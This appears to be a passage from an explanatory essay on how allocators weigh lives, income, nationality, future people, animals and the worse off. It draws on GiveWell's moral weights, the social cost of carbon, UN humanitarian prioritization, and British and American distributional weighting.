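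The value of averting a death is harder to justify. In 2008 GiveWell preferred to leave such judgements to donors. By 2017 each staff member was submitting weights, and for several years GiveWell used the median. In early 2019 averting a child's death was worth 48 doublings, and averting an adult's death was worth 85. Some staff had considered how personhood develops with age, or how many people depend on an adult's earnings. But the staff knew little about the lives of the people they were trying to help, and the weights shifted as employees came and went.

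### What poor households said

GiveWell paid IDinsight, a research organisation, to survey people in the kind of communities its grants serve. *Lessons from Applying Value of Statistical Life and Alternate Methods* (Redfern, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the survey. Between May and September 2019, interviewers spoke to 1,820 people from poor households in two areas of Kenya and two of Ghana. The respondents lived on an average of $329 a year, and 44 percent could read and write.

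One set of questions measured willingness to pay. Respondents imagined a disease that would kill 20 in every 1,000 people over ten years, and said how much they would pay, in instalments if they liked, for a medicine that would cut the risk to 15 in 1,000. GiveWell's *Research on Moral Weights* reports averages of $204 for a child under five and $169 for anyone older. Dividing by the 5-in-1,000 reduction in risk gives about $41,000 and $34,000 per death averted. IDinsight converted these to 143 and 118 doublings, which implies that one doubling is worth about $285.

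Small probabilities confused many respondents. Only about a third could say whether a risk of 1 in 100 or 2 in 1,000 is larger. IDinsight dropped the 37 percent who failed its checks of understanding, but the rest were not very consistent either. Those first asked about a medicine twice as effective would pay only about 50 percent more than those first asked about the less effective one. The estimated value of a life therefore depends on the risk reduction the interviewer mentions, and a larger reduction would have produced a lower value.

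The other questions asked respondents to choose for their community. One program might save six children and give $1,000 to each of five families, while another saved five children and gave $1,000 to each of ten families. If a respondent kept choosing to save the extra child, the interviewer raised the number of families, eventually to 10,000. About 38 percent never switched to cash, even at $10 million for one life, and some of them spoke of the sanctity of life. Another 8 percent always chose cash.

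These choices implied that saving a child under five was worth 318 doublings and saving an older person 167, but a statistical model cannot sensibly estimate an exchange rate from people who refuse to trade. Redfern and colleagues estimated that saving a child was worth 14.5 cash transfers in Kenya, where 24 percent never switched, and 201 in Ghana, where 52 percent never switched. At $285 per doubling, that is about 51 doublings in Kenya and 705 in Ghana, and each estimate's standard error is several times the estimate itself. A related set of choices implied that saving people over forty had negative value, which few respondents can have meant.

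Even with a perfect survey, an allocator would have to decide how far to defer to it. People who live on $329 a year know better than any donor what another $300 does for a household. When they say that no amount of cash can outweigh a life, they are expressing a moral view. An allocator may disagree with that view, but is then no longer following the recipients' preferences.

GiveWell granted IDinsight $299,083 in January 2025 to try better methods. IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* reports on pilots in Kenya and India. Researchers had respondents explain the questions back to them, gave them time to think, and warned them that people often answer hypothetical questions unrealistically. They also tried rewards designed to encourage honest answers. None of this made the answers more consistent than in 2019, and roughly a quarter of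 respondents still would not trade a child's life for any number of cash transfers.

IDinsight now recommends the 2019 willingness-to-pay questions for comparing deaths with income. If GiveWell followed that advice and dropped the choice experiment, the survey's figure for a young child would be 143, whereas averaging the two methods gives about 230. The pilots also covered anaemia and contraception. Almost nobody chose cash over a young woman's access to family planning. According to IDinsight's *Measuring people’s preferences as a case study in shifting power*, respondents engaged better when interviewers helped them imagine the situation and then asked what they would pay.

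### The weights in 2026

After the 2019 survey, GiveWell raised the value of averting a death to 100 doublings for children and adults alike. For a child, that was a little over halfway between the staff's 48 and the lower of the survey's two estimates. GiveWell then adjusted the figure for age, using a 2020 survey of about 70 of its largest donors. The age curve gives 60 percent of the weight to the donors' answers, 30 percent to years of life lost and 10 percent to the views of one staff member near the median. Averting the death of a newborn counts for 84 doublings, of a five-year-old 134, of a forty-year-old 86 and of someone over eighty 12. GiveWell gave the donors' answers the most weight chiefly because their curve looked the most plausible, so staff judgement still had a large effect on the result.

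GiveWell uses a different rate for programs that aim to raise incomes. In September 2025 GiveWell (2025) announced that it would judge these programs as if saving a life were worth about 50 doublings, because some staff, donors and recipients value income more highly than its standard weights imply. It set aside up to $10 million for the first year, less than 3 percent of what it had granted in 2024. The rate of 50 appears again in GiveWell's *GiveDirectly — Pilots of Cash Transfer Program Variations, November 2025* (2026), which explains a $4.6 million grant. GiveWell's *How We’re Searching for the Best Ways to Help in 2026* (2026) lists no project to revise the weights.

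No single formula can justify counting a doubling twice as heavily in one set of grants as in another. GiveWell defends its weights as a tool about which reasonable people disagree. In GiveWell's *Expanding Our Search for Cost-Effective Ways to Reduce Poverty*, its chief executive, Elie Hassenfeld, says that the weights involve philosophical questions without clear true answers, and that GiveWell has no special skill at answering them.

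In the example fund, option A's 2,000 doublings tie with option B's 20 deaths averted when a death averted is worth 100 doublings.

| Source of the weight | A child's death averted is worth | A | B | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GiveWell's staff, August 2019 | 47 | 2,000 | 940 | A |
| GiveWell's income programs, 2026 | 50 | 2,000 | 1,000 | A |
| GiveWell's starting figure after the survey | 100 | 2,000 | 2,000 | Tie |
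| GiveWell's malaria programs, under-fives, 2026 | 116 | 2,000 | 2,320 | B |
| Survey, willingness to pay | 143 | 2,000 | 2,860 | B |
| Survey, choices for the community | 318 | 2,000 | 6,360 | B |

The age curve could also change the case for option C. If everyone it saved were over eighty, its 100 deaths averted would be worth 1,200 doublings, about half as much as B at 116, even with no reduction for the fifty-year wait.

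At a weight of 50, A scores twice as high as B, but at 116, B leads by only 16 percent. If B saved 17 children instead of 20, its score would fall to 1,972 and A would lead again. The options are this close only because the fund pays $50,000 for each death averted. GiveWell's rough figure for malaria is $5,000, and at that price B would score higher at any weight above 10. Estimates for cash can also change a lot. In late 2024 GiveWell concluded that the main program of GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor households, was three to four times as cost-effective as it had thought, which is proportionally a bigger change than moving the weight from 116 to 50.

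## Deciding who counts as a beneficiary

An allocator has to decide who counts before it can apply a moral weight to anyone's benefit. In the formula W, leaving someone out means setting their weight a(i) to zero. A person with a small weight may still get help if it takes few enough resources, but when the weight is zero, no benefit to that person can raise an option's score, however large the benefit or however few resources it takes.

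Suppose the example fund counted only Americans, and the poor households in option A and the children in option B all lived abroad. Options A and B would both score zero. Option C would still have a small score, because Americans, at 4 percent of humanity, might account for 4 of the 100 deaths that each $1 million averts. All three trustees would have to choose C and pay $250,000 per American death averted, five times the cost of saving a child under B.

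Few allocators announce that they give some people zero weight. They usually do it through a technical choice, such as which damages economists add up or which districts a survey covers.

### Nationality and the social cost of carbon

The social cost of carbon is the estimated harm, in dollars, from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide. An American agency that wants to limit car exhaust can multiply this figure by the tons avoided and compare the result with the cost to carmakers. Because the gas spreads through the whole atmosphere, most of the harm falls on people outside the United States, and the agency has to decide whether to count that harm.

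| Administration | Whose harm counts | Discount rate | Dollars per ton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama | Everyone's | 3% | About 42 |
| Trump, first term | Americans' | 3% and 7% | Under 5 |
| Biden, from 2021 | Everyone's | 3% | 51 |
| Biden's environment agency, 2023 | Everyone's | 2% | 190 |
| Trump, second term | Americans', unless the law requires more | – | No official figure |

The figures for Obama and for Trump's first term come from the reporter Lisa Friedman, and those for Biden from Policy Interns' *The Social Cost of Carbon* (2025). In 2017, Trump's officials changed both the beneficiaries and the discount rate, which reduces the value given to later harm. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, separated the effects of the two changes in 2020. At the same 3 percent rate, a ton did about $50 of harm worldwide and about $7 in the United States,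 so leaving out foreigners removed roughly six-sevenths of the value. Raising the rate to 7 percent cut the remaining $7 to about $1. The later increase from $51 to $190 came from a lower discount rate and newer research on damages, with the same people counted.

Trump's officials could cite 2003 guidance under which agencies should focus on domestic effects and use discount rates of 3 and 7 percent. Obama's economists had departed from that guidance on both points, according to *New White House Guidance Moves ‘Social Cost of Carbon’ Metric*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff.

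The Congressional Research Service (2025) gives two arguments for the global figure that appeal to Americans' own interests. Damage abroad can spill over and hurt them, and American emissions cuts may persuade other countries to make cuts of their own. Suppose avoiding a ton of emissions costs $20. If every country counts only the harm within its borders, even the United States, with $7 at stake, will refuse to pay. Each country then suffers damage from the others' emissions that would have been cheaper to prevent. An official who gives foreigners no weight could therefore use the global figure as long as other governments respond with their own cuts, though opponents doubt that they will. An official who counts foreigners fully would use it regardless of how other governments respond.

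In January 2025 President Trump disbanded the group that produced the estimates. *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (Clark, 2025) then directed agencies to analyse greenhouse gases only as far as the law plainly requires, and to consider only domestic effects unless the law demands more. Even when agencies must count the tons emitted, they were told not to put a dollar value on the harm. In June 2025 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to repeal limits on power plants without putting a price on the extra climate damage in its analysis, as Chemnick (2025) reported in *EPA leaves social cost of carbon on the cutting-room floor*. In February 2026 the agency also repealed its climate standards for vehicles, arguing that the Clean Air Act does not authorise standards "in response to global climate change concerns" (Pillion, 2026).

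Clark refuses to name a figure on the grounds that the uncertainties are too great. Official figures have indeed ranged widely, from about $1 to $190. But leaving a harm out of a sum has the same effect on the total as valuing it at zero, which is lower than any of those figures. The first Trump administration gave foreigners a weight of zero, and the present policy leaves out climate harm to Americans as well.

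### Severity and the UN's appeals

The United Nations doesn't exclude people by nationality when it plans emergency aid, but it has far less money than its plans require. Each December its humanitarian office, OCHA, publishes a global appeal that gives the number of people in need, the number aid groups aim to help, and the cost. After donor governments cut aid in early 2025, the UN's relief chief, Tom Fletcher, asked every country team to review its plan and choose the people to help first, a process OCHA called "hyper-prioritization".

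OCHA described the procedure in *A hyper-prioritized Global Humanitarian Overview 2025* (2025). Analysts combine problems such as hunger, disease and lack of shelter into one severity score for each area, from 1 to 5. Country teams started with the areas at level 4 ("extreme") and level 5 ("catastrophic"). There they kept the activities that save lives, including protection from violence, and they could add areas or activities to suit local conditions. OCHA also told them to give unrestricted cash where feasible.

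Planners of refugee and migrant programs, which often span several countries, sorted activities into tiers. They put food, water, shelter, emergency health care and registration first, then schooling and support for livelihoods. They mostly left out long-term work, such as helping refugees integrate.

At the start of 2025, aid groups had planned to help 189.5 million people, but by June the target had fallen to 178.7 million. The new list contained 114.4 million, about 40 percent fewer than the original plan, and would cost $29.1 billion instead of $44 billion. OCHA published it with a statement from Fletcher that the original appeal "remains fully valid and should be fully funded".

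In principle, then, people outside the list still counted and only had to wait. But the 2025 appeal raised only $12 billion, according to Africanews' *Global humanitarian crisis worsens, UN seeks $23 Billion for 2026* (2025). That was less than half of what the people on the list needed. If donors had followed the list strictly, the money would have run out before meeting those needs, and nobody else would have received anything.

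OCHA's *Global Humanitarian Overview 2026* (2025) counts 239 million people in need. Aid groups aim to help 135 million of them at a cost of $33 billion, and they give priority to 87 million, whose aid would cost $23 billion. Azubuike's *UN needs $14.3b more to save 87m lives facing severe global crises* (2026) reports that donors had given or pledged $8.7 billion by March.

Helping the first group costs about $264 a person, and helping the other 48 million costs about $208. The UN could therefore reach more people by starting with the second group, though average costs don't measure how much the money helps each person. OCHA's *2026 Global Humanitarian Overview* bases its order of priority on the principle of impartiality, which calls for reaching people in the most urgent distress first.

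With a cut-off like this, a change of one level can move a whole district into or out of the priority group. Cameroon's planners give priority to areas at level 4. For 2026, according to OCHA, analysts raised the district of Bui from 3 to 4 and lowered its neighbours Boyo and Donga-Mantung from 4 to 3. ICVA's *Collective Humanitarian Planning NGO Position Paper* (2025) reports concern among aid groups and donors that analysts apply the method inconsistently and without enough transparency.

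Many critics accept that scarce money should go to the worst-off places but object to how the number of people counted as in need has been reduced. It fell by 100 million between 2023 and 2026, from 339 million. Damian Lilly and Mike Pearson, writing in allAfrica (2026), argue that need grew over those years, judging by hunger and internal displacement. They attribute the fall partly to new methods and partly to an "arbitrary redefinition" of need under political pressure to keep the figures down. Planners now concentrate on needs that follow a shock, such as a war, flood or epidemic, and leave out those that come from long-standing poverty.

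OCHA's *Myanmar Humanitarian Needs and Response Plan 2026* counts 16.2 million people in need, 5.7 million fewer than a year earlier. The 2025 plan covered the whole country, but the 2026 plan covers only 227 of 330 townships, nearly all affected by conflict or the 2025 earthquake. Analysts also corrected their population figures. OCHA states that the 2026 method would have given 16.2 million for 2025 too, so the entire drop comes from changes in how analysts counted.

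The planners targeted 4.9 million of those 16.2 million people and gave priority to 2.6 million of them. Severity mattered most, but OCHA acknowledges that the planners also considered access, staff capacity and expected funding. By the end of September 2026, aid groups had reached 89 percent of the priority group, according to UN Myanmar (2026), and about 83 percent of the others on the target list, judging from its totals. Those counts may include people who got help only once. Still, being on the target list seems to have mattered much more than having priority within it, and 11.3 million people in need were not on the list.

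Lilly and Pearson also object that planners set targets by guessing what donors will pay, in the belief that donors give more when the figures look achievable. They found no statistical support for this belief. In countries from Chad to Somalia, changing the amount requested made little difference to what donors gave.

Concern Worldwide's *UN humanitarian overview reveals millions of people at risk* (2025) reports that planners in Yemen cut the number of people they aimed to help with nutrition from 7.8 million to 2 million. The charity's chief executive, Dominic Crowley, argues that people whose need is not yet extreme will reach that point if nobody helps them. If he is right, ranking by present severity could produce more severe cases later, which the Norwegian Refugee Council's *Mind the Gap* (2025) warns would probably cost more to treat.

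In the 2026 overview, OCHA openly attributes the lower count to "more focused analysis, rather than a reduction in suffering". Its *2026 Humanitarian Needs and Response Plan* (2026) gives a similar explanation for a 20 percent fall in Somalia. Part of the global fall also comes from plans that OCHA ended or left out, which had covered about 50 million people in need in 2025. Several of those plans dealt with a single cyclone or drought, while in other places OCHA expects governments and development agencies to take over. Fletcher's answer to "Why 87 million?" was that the plan shows where to focus first.

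This is a good reply to anyone who accuses the UN of hiding the redefinition, but taking people out of the count of need also erases the record of what donors declined to fund. The gap between the number of people in need and the number planners can pay to help shrinks, although nobody has received anything. Lilly and Pearson want independent experts to check the count of need, and donors to forecast their giving so that planners no longer have to guess.

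Ahead of the joint appeal for 2027, several UN agencies published their own appeals. The World Food Programme is asking for $12.1 billion to feed 91 million of at least 266 million acutely hungry people, according to WAM's *WFP will require $12.1 billion to assist 91 million people in 2027* (2026). The Food and Agriculture Organization wants $2.99 billion for 80 million people, about 20 percent more money than it sought last year. The refugee agency has lowered its request from $10.6 billion for 2025 to $8.5 billion for 2026 and $7.1 billion for 2027, according to Arab News' *UN refugee agency seeks $7.1 billion in 2027* (2026). That is a drop of a third, while the number of displaced people fell by only about 4 percent during 2025. The agency's requests seem to follow its income, much as Lilly and Pearson describe.

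### People who do not exist yet

Many of the people who would die in option C's pandemic have not been born yet. An allocator might discount them, giving them less weight because they live later. A separate question is whether it is good to bring an extra happy person into existence, and how that compares with saving someone who is already alive.

In a hypothetical world of ten people, nine will have a lifetime welfare of 70 each. The tenth, Ana, will die young with a total of 10 unless the allocator pays for a treatment that raises it to 60. The same money could instead help a couple have a child, Ben, whose lifetime welfare would also be 60.

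| Choice | Total welfare | Average welfare | Gain to people who exist anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 640 | 64 | 0 |
| Save Ana | 690 | 69 | 50 |
| Enable Ben to exist | 700 | 63.6 | 0 |

On the total view, which adds up everyone's welfare, creating Ben is best because his life would be worth 60, while saving Ana would add only 50. On the average view, creating Ben is worse than doing nothing, even though he would be glad to be alive and would harm nobody. On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be better only if it is better for somebody. Ben's absence would be bad for no one, so creating him is no improvement on doing nothing, and saving Ana is best. The philosopher Jan Narveson described this position as in favour of making people happy but neutral about making happy people.

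All three views have consequences that most people dislike. The total view ranks a trillion people with a welfare of 1 above ten billion people with a welfare of 70, because the trillion have more welfare in total. Derek Parfit, who made the problem famous in 1984, called this the repugnant conclusion. On the average view, if everyone alive were in misery at −50, adding someone at −40 would count as an improvement.

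Parfit also found a problem for person-affecting views. Who gets born depends on exactly when their parents conceive, and a large program changes the timing of many people's lives. If the fund chose C, the young people alive fifty years later might mostly be different people from those who would have been born otherwise. On a strict person-affecting view, C then gets little credit for saving them, because most of them would not have existed without it. By the same reasoning, a government that poisoned the water supply of 2080 could claim to have harmed few of its victims. Some defenders respond by comparing how well off future people are in each case, whoever they turn out to be. This restores the credit to C, but the view no longer rests on benefits to particular individuals.

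These views also value option B differently, although its children are alive today. Parents who lose a child often have another. In a 2014 review for GiveWell, the economist David Roodman concluded that where couples plan their family size, saving a child tends to prevent close to one later birth. Suppose saving B's 20 children meant 15 fewer births, and the children never born would have had lives just as good. On the total view, the benefit of B would be a net gain of about five lives, plus the grief spared to parents, while on a person-affecting view all 20 lives saved would count. So a trustee who adopts the total view in order to favour C may also have to value B less.

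### Animals

The fund's instruction mentions only humankind, which seems to give animals a weight of zero. English judges took a similar approach in two charity cases, where they weighed the benefit to people. In 1915 the Court of Appeal accepted a gift to protect animals as charitable because kindness to animals encourages humane feelings in people. In 1947 the House of Lords refused charitable status to a society that opposed experiments on animals, partly because ending the experiments would set back human medicine.

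An allocator who wants to count animals needs a way to weigh the welfare of one species against that of another. One approach uses the welfare range, the difference between the worst and the best that an animal can feel at a given moment, with the human range set at 1. In 2023 Rethink Priorities, an American research organisation, published estimates for eleven farmed species from a project led by the philosopher Bob Fischer. The researchers compiled about 90 traits that might indicate how intensely an animal can feel, such as whether it gives up food to avoid pain or behaves as if anxious. They searched the scientific literature for evidence of each trait in each species, combined the results using several models, and adjusted for the chance that the species feels nothing.

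The middle estimates were about 0.52 for pigs, 0.33 for chickens, 0.06 for salmon and 0.03 for shrimp. These estimates are very uncertain; for chickens, the researchers' 90 percent range ran from 0.002 to 0.87. The researchers assumed that welfare consists only of pleasure and pain, and that equal amounts of welfare matter equally in any species. Comparing neuron counts instead puts a chicken at about 0.003. Fischer's team rejected neuron counts as a measure on their own, because there is little evidence that more neurons make feelings more intense.

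Invented figures show how much depends on the choice. Suppose $1 million could move a million hens out of cages for a year, improving each hen's life by a twentieth of her welfare range. If that range is 0.33 of a human's, the benefit equals 16,500 years of the full human range. Suppose also that neutral lies in the middle of the human range, and that each of option B's 20 children lives another sixty years, halfway between neutral and the best a person can feel. Each of those years is worth a quarter of the range, so B scores 300, and the hens' benefit is 55 times larger. Using the neuron count instead reduces the hens' score to about 150, which makes B the better option. The two options tie when a chicken's range is 0.006 of a human's, which is well inside Rethink Priorities' range of estimates.

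Real campaigns may be much cheaper than that. Saulius Šimčikas, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, estimated in 2019 that campaigns to make companies treat chickens better had affected between 9 and 120 years of chicken life per dollar. Even at 9 years per dollar, the hens would take priority over the children at any welfare range above about 0.0007, including the one based on neuron count. A trustee who still wants to put the children first could dispute the guess that leaving a cage is worth a twentieth of a hen's range, or deny that equal suffering matters equally across species. Choosing a cautious welfare range would not be enough unless it was very close to zero.

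## How much more a gain to the worse off should count

An allocator who counts two people equally can have good reason to help one first. An extra $500 does far more for someone living on $500 a year than for someone living on $50,000. Economists call this the diminishing marginal utility of income. Prioritarianism is the separate view that even an equal gain in welfare matters more when it goes to someone badly off.

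Suppose a single dose of painkiller would spare either of two patients the same hour of pain, and one of them has had a much harder life. Diminishing utility gives no reason to favor either patient, because both would gain the same amount. A prioritarian would give the dose to the patient with the harder life.

Either idea can justify a distributional weight, a number that makes a gain count for more or less depending on how well off the recipient is. But an allocator who doesn't know which idea a weight is based on may count the same disadvantage twice.

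### What an extra dollar is worth

Economists usually describe the value of income with the formula

u(c) = c^(1−η) / (1 − η), or u(c) = ln c when η = 1

The value of an extra dollar to a person is proportional to 1/c^η, where c is the person's income and η, the elasticity, sets how fast that value falls as income rises. The same small gain is therefore worth 10^η times as much to someone with a tenth of another person's income, which is 10 times at η = 1 and 100 times at η = 2.

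The ratio is smaller for larger sums because the poorer person's income rises a lot as the money arrives. The table compares $500 for someone on $500 a year with $500 for someone on $5,000.

| η | Gain in u for the person on $500 | Gain in u for the person on $5,000 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.693 | 0.0953 | 7 |
| 1.4 | 0.0504 | 0.0031 | 16 |
| 2 | 0.001 | 0.000018 | 55 |

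An allocator who counts doublings of income has already chosen η = 1. If the example fund gave option A's grants to people on $5,000 instead of $500, each $1 million would buy about 275 doublings instead of 2,000. A would then beat B only if averting a death were worth less than about 14 doublings.

### What a gain in welfare is worth

Prioritarians also apply the flattening curve v from the formula for W. In *The Pigou-Dalton Principle and the Structure of Distributive Justice*, Adler (2013) separates two ideas behind this. The Pigou-Dalton principle holds that moving some welfare from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement if no welfare is lost, the two don't swap ranks and nobody else is affected. Separability holds that the value of a person's gain doesn't depend on how anyone else is doing. Adler accepts both but thinks the case for Pigou-Dalton is stronger.

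Diminishing utility alone made the $500 worth 7 times as much to the poorer person. If welfare is the number of doublings of income above $250 a year, and v is the square root of welfare, applying v raises this to about 13 times. With zero welfare set at $125 instead, it is about 11 times.

The more sharply v bends, the more priority the worse off get. The limit is maximin, which ranks outcomes only by the welfare of the worst-off person. Leximin does the same but breaks ties by comparing the second worst off, then the third, and so on. Maximin ranks welfare levels of 3, 5 and 9 equal to 3, 8 and 9, while leximin ranks the second set higher. The philosopher John Rawls defended a form of maximin, though for income and other all-purpose goods rather than for welfare.

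Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne, in *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*, reject both ends of this range. Adding up unweighted welfare gives the worse off no priority. Leximin ranks a tiny benefit for one badly off person above enormous benefits for any number of people who are slightly better off. Under leximin, the fund's trustees would have to find the worst life that any of their options could improve and spend whatever it took to improve it.

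### Whether impartiality leads to priority

*Impartiality, Solidarity, and Priority in the Theory of Justice* (Moreno-Ternero and Roemer, 2004) shows that dividing resources from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing which person you will turn out to be, often favours the better off. The veil is a popular argument for giving priority to the worse off, because it seems natural that someone behind it would protect the worst position in case it turned out to be theirs. The paper builds on Harsanyi's version, in which an observer has an equal chance of becoming each person and adopts that person's attitude to risk.

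In an invented case that fits their model, Clara and David share 100 units of wealth. David has a disability that makes daily life expensive, so he needs four times as much wealth as Clara to be equally well off. How the observer divides the wealth depends on how cautious the two are about risk, which η also measures. At η = 0.5, Clara gets 80 and David 20, because a unit of wealth produces more welfare for Clara. At η = 1, they get 50 each. At η = 2, David gets 67, still short of the 80 he would need to be as well off as Clara.

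Most estimates of η are above 1, which would favour David here. But this would be because people dislike gambling, and a society more willing to take risks would give him less. Moreno-Ternero and Roemer still believe in priority for the worse off, so they add a principle of solidarity, roughly that everyone's fortunes should rise or fall together. They admit they have no argument that justice requires solidarity, and conclude that a theory will yield priority only if its author assumes something very close to it.

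Adler also thinks the veil gives no clear support for priority. He starts instead from Thomas Nagel's idea that everyone has a claim to be made better off and that a worse-off person's claim is stronger. This will not persuade utilitarians, who think the strength of a claim depends only on how much the person would gain.

### How economists estimate η

Researchers can infer η from how people behave when money is at risk. Someone with η = 1 would swap an even chance of $500 or $2,000 for a certain $1,000, while someone with η = 2 would settle for $800. Others use surveys to measure how quickly life satisfaction levels off as income rises.

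Tax schedules offer another route, if legislators mean to take an equal amount of welfare from everyone. In that case

η = ln(1 − marginal tax rate) / ln(1 − average tax rate)

For someone who pays 20 percent of their income in tax and 30 percent of their next dollar, this gives η = 1.6.

In 2023 the White House budget office, OMB, combined 1,636 estimates from 158 studies and settled on 1.4. Its evidence included saving, working hours, attitudes to risk, life satisfaction and what people would pay for safety. It left out tax schedules, because they reflect legislators' ideas of fairness rather than how much people value money.

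OMB called its estimate robust, but only three of the 1,636 figures come from the research on safety, and without them the result is 1.5. The economists Daniel Acland and David Greenberg, whose data OMB used, got 1.6, or 1.8 when they kept only studies of individual-level data. For someone with a tenth of the median income, increasing the estimate from 1.4 to 1.8 raises the weight from 25 to 63. The data also come almost entirely from Britain and the United States, so applying them to people on $500 a year is a big extrapolation.

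### Weights in British and American guidance

The British Treasury tells officials how to weight gains in HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), its guide to appraising public spending:

weight = (national median income ÷ the group's median income)^1.3

Analysts first adjust incomes for the size and make-up of each household. A pound then counts as £2.46 for a group on half the median income and 41p for a group on twice the median. Moving £1,000 from the richer group to the poorer one adds about £2,060 to the weighted total, while the unweighted total stays the same.

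Officials can choose whether to use these weights, but they must also show the unweighted figures. In *The Green Book 2026*, an article for London's public data site, Webster (2026) explains that distribution is one of several considerations in a "balanced judgement" about value for money. The Treasury also doesn't use a consistent value for η. Its *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* assumes 1.0.

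For about a year, American agencies could use similar weights. In November 2023 OMB revised Circular A-4, its guidance on comparing the costs and benefits of regulations, to let agencies weight gains with an η of 1.4 if they also showed the traditional figures. OMB argued that the traditional method has weights too, since it values a dollar equally whoever gets it. That amounts to η = 0, which the evidence doesn't support.

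OMB exempted risks to life from the weights. Agencies already use one value for a given reduction in the risk of death, whatever the income of the people protected. Richer people would pay more for that protection, in roughly the same proportion as the weights would reduce the value of their dollars, so a single value already includes the weighting. The economist Kip Viscusi warns in *Why Office of Management and Budget's social welfare function is not society's* that weighting it again would make protection inequitable by counting poor people's lives for more than rich people's.

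The new Circular A-4 applied to proposed rules from March 2024, according to *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*. That year, the Food and Drug Administration published the first weighted analysis in the Federal Register, according to an economist who worked on it (Washington Center for Equitable Growth, *Distributional weighting in benefit cost analysis is practical and effective*, 2025). On January 31, 2025, President Trump ordered OMB to revoke the circular and bring back the 2003 version (Federal Register, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, 2025).

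Economists had disagreed about the weights from the start. Many wrote to OMB in support, but *What OIRA peer reviewers advised regarding notable proposed updates to Circular A-4* (2025) concludes that most of the nine official reviewers thought the changes on distribution were ill-advised.

### NICE's severity modifier

QALYs measure health rather than money, so an agency that weights them gives priority to people who are badly off. NICE multiplies the QALYs a treatment gains by 1.2 if the condition is severe enough and by 1.7 if it is even more severe, as its staff describe in *From Health Technology Assessment to Clinical Guidelines*. With the higher weight, a drug that costs £34,000 per QALY counts as if it cost £20,000.

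University of Sheffield's *Severity Weights in NICE Technology Appraisals* explains how NICE measures severity. Analysts estimate how many QALYs patients can expect under current care and compare that with the number expected for people of the same age and sex in the general population. The absolute shortfall is the number of QALYs lost, and the proportional shortfall is the share lost. A loss of 12 QALYs or 85 percent raises the weight on QALYs gained to 1.2, and a loss of 18 QALYs or 95 percent raises it to 1.7.

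Suppose a 30-year-old would normally expect 22 more QALYs but will get 3. The loss of 19 QALYs is large enough for the 1.7 weight, although the share lost is only 86 percent. An 80-year-old who will get 0.2 QALYs instead of 5 loses only 4.8, but this is 96 percent, so the weight is also 1.7. Both calculations count only future QALYs. Someone who has been ill since birth gets no extra weight for the bad years they have already lived, but would on Adler's whole-life view.

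The evidence for these particular numbers is thin. In 2022 the modifier replaced a bonus for treatments that extend the lives of dying patients. According to NICE's *Review of the implementation of the severity modifier* (2024), NICE designed the new weights to take no more from other patients than the old bonus had. NICE therefore took its overall amount of priority from the old policy, even though British surveys had typically found no public support for an end-of-life bonus (OHE, *NICE's severity modifier*).

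A later survey suggests that people would give priority at much lower levels of severity. Hayes analysed 990 responses in *Understanding Societal Preferences for Priority by Disease Severity in England and Wales*. According to *Is NICE Too Severe With Severity?*, people on average drew the line for "severe" at a proportional shortfall of about 50 percent and for "very severe" at about 65 percent. The median weight levelled off at 1.75, close to NICE's maximum. Pharmacy Business' *People willing to pay more for medicines to treat severe conditions* reports that the drug industry's trade association paid for the research. The association's members would benefit from lower cut-offs.

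If NICE lowered the cut-offs without a larger budget, patients with milder conditions would lose out. In September 2024 its staff recommended keeping the modifier unchanged and doing more research. NICE and the health department have since commissioned a larger survey that could inform the weights, according to NICE's *Questions from the public* (2026).

### Leaving redistribution to taxes

Many economists accept that an extra pound does more for a poor person but want agencies to ignore this when they choose projects. With a weight of 2.46, an official would approve a scheme that costs median households £200 and brings poorer households £100, because the £100 counts as £246. If the government could deliver the same £100 through taxes and benefits at a total cost of £150, both groups could do better without the scheme. On this argument, no weight should exceed the cost of delivering £1 through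 taxes and benefits, which would limit the weight here to 1.5.

OMB replies that governments rarely compensate the people who lose from a particular rule, so the better alternative is mostly theoretical. That is a fair point about politics, but it doesn't show that a regulator should accept every scheme the weights favour. The objection is much weaker for the example fund, because its trustees can't tax anyone and no world government redistributes income to people on $500 a year. But the trustees can hand out cash, so they should reject any program that does less for poor households than option A would for the same money.

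### Choosing weights to get an answer

Weights also give officials more ways to reach the result they want. Healthcare Economist (2024), summarising Viscusi, gives the example of two cities, each half rich and half poor. Rich and poor live in separate neighbourhoods in one city and side by side in the other.

Suppose a project brings $1 million to each half of a city. Residents of the poor half have half the national median income, and residents of the rich half have one and a half times the median. At η = 1.4, an analyst who has income data for each half gets a weighted benefit of about $3.2 million. An analyst who has only the city's average income, which equals the national median, gets $2 million for the same project.

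OMB answered that coarse data distort every kind of estimate and that analysts should use the finest data they can. Finer data help with honest mistakes, but an agency could still choose to apply weights only to rules that look better with them. Publishing the formula in advance and showing both the weighted and unweighted totals makes this selective use easier to spot.

Companies have an incentive to claim NICE's severity modifier. *Frequency and Acceptability of Severity Modifier in NICE Technology Appraisals* found 41 appraisals in which companies claimed it, and in 15 of them the independent reviewers disagreed at least in part. The reviewers could object because NICE has a written definition of severity, whereas an official who appeals to "fairness" without a formula is harder to challenge.

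### Many small gains against one grave loss

Rawls's deeper objection to adding up welfare was that it ignores the separateness of persons. A person can sensibly accept a painful operation for better health later, because the same person gets the benefit. A utilitarian reasons about society in the same way, although one person may bear the pain while others get the benefit.

The philosopher John Taurek went further in 1977. In his example, a supply of medicine can save either one person who needs all of it or five people who need a fifth each. Taurek would flip a coin, because no one stands to lose more than their own life. A common reply is that if one life against one life is a tie, adding a second person to one side must make some difference. Otherwise, the decision would be the same as if that person didn't exist. T. M. Scanlon accepts an argument of this kind when the harms are equally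 serious. This argument would let the fund's trustees count the deaths that B and C avert.

Scanlon objects to adding up trivial benefits. Fleurbaey and colleagues describe his case of a person suffering an hour of extremely painful electric shocks, which we can stop only by depriving several million people of 15 minutes of World Cup coverage. Scanlon would stop the shocks however many people are watching. Prioritarian weights can't guarantee that answer. If, after weighting, ending the shocks counts a million times as much as one viewer's 15 minutes, two million viewers outweigh it.

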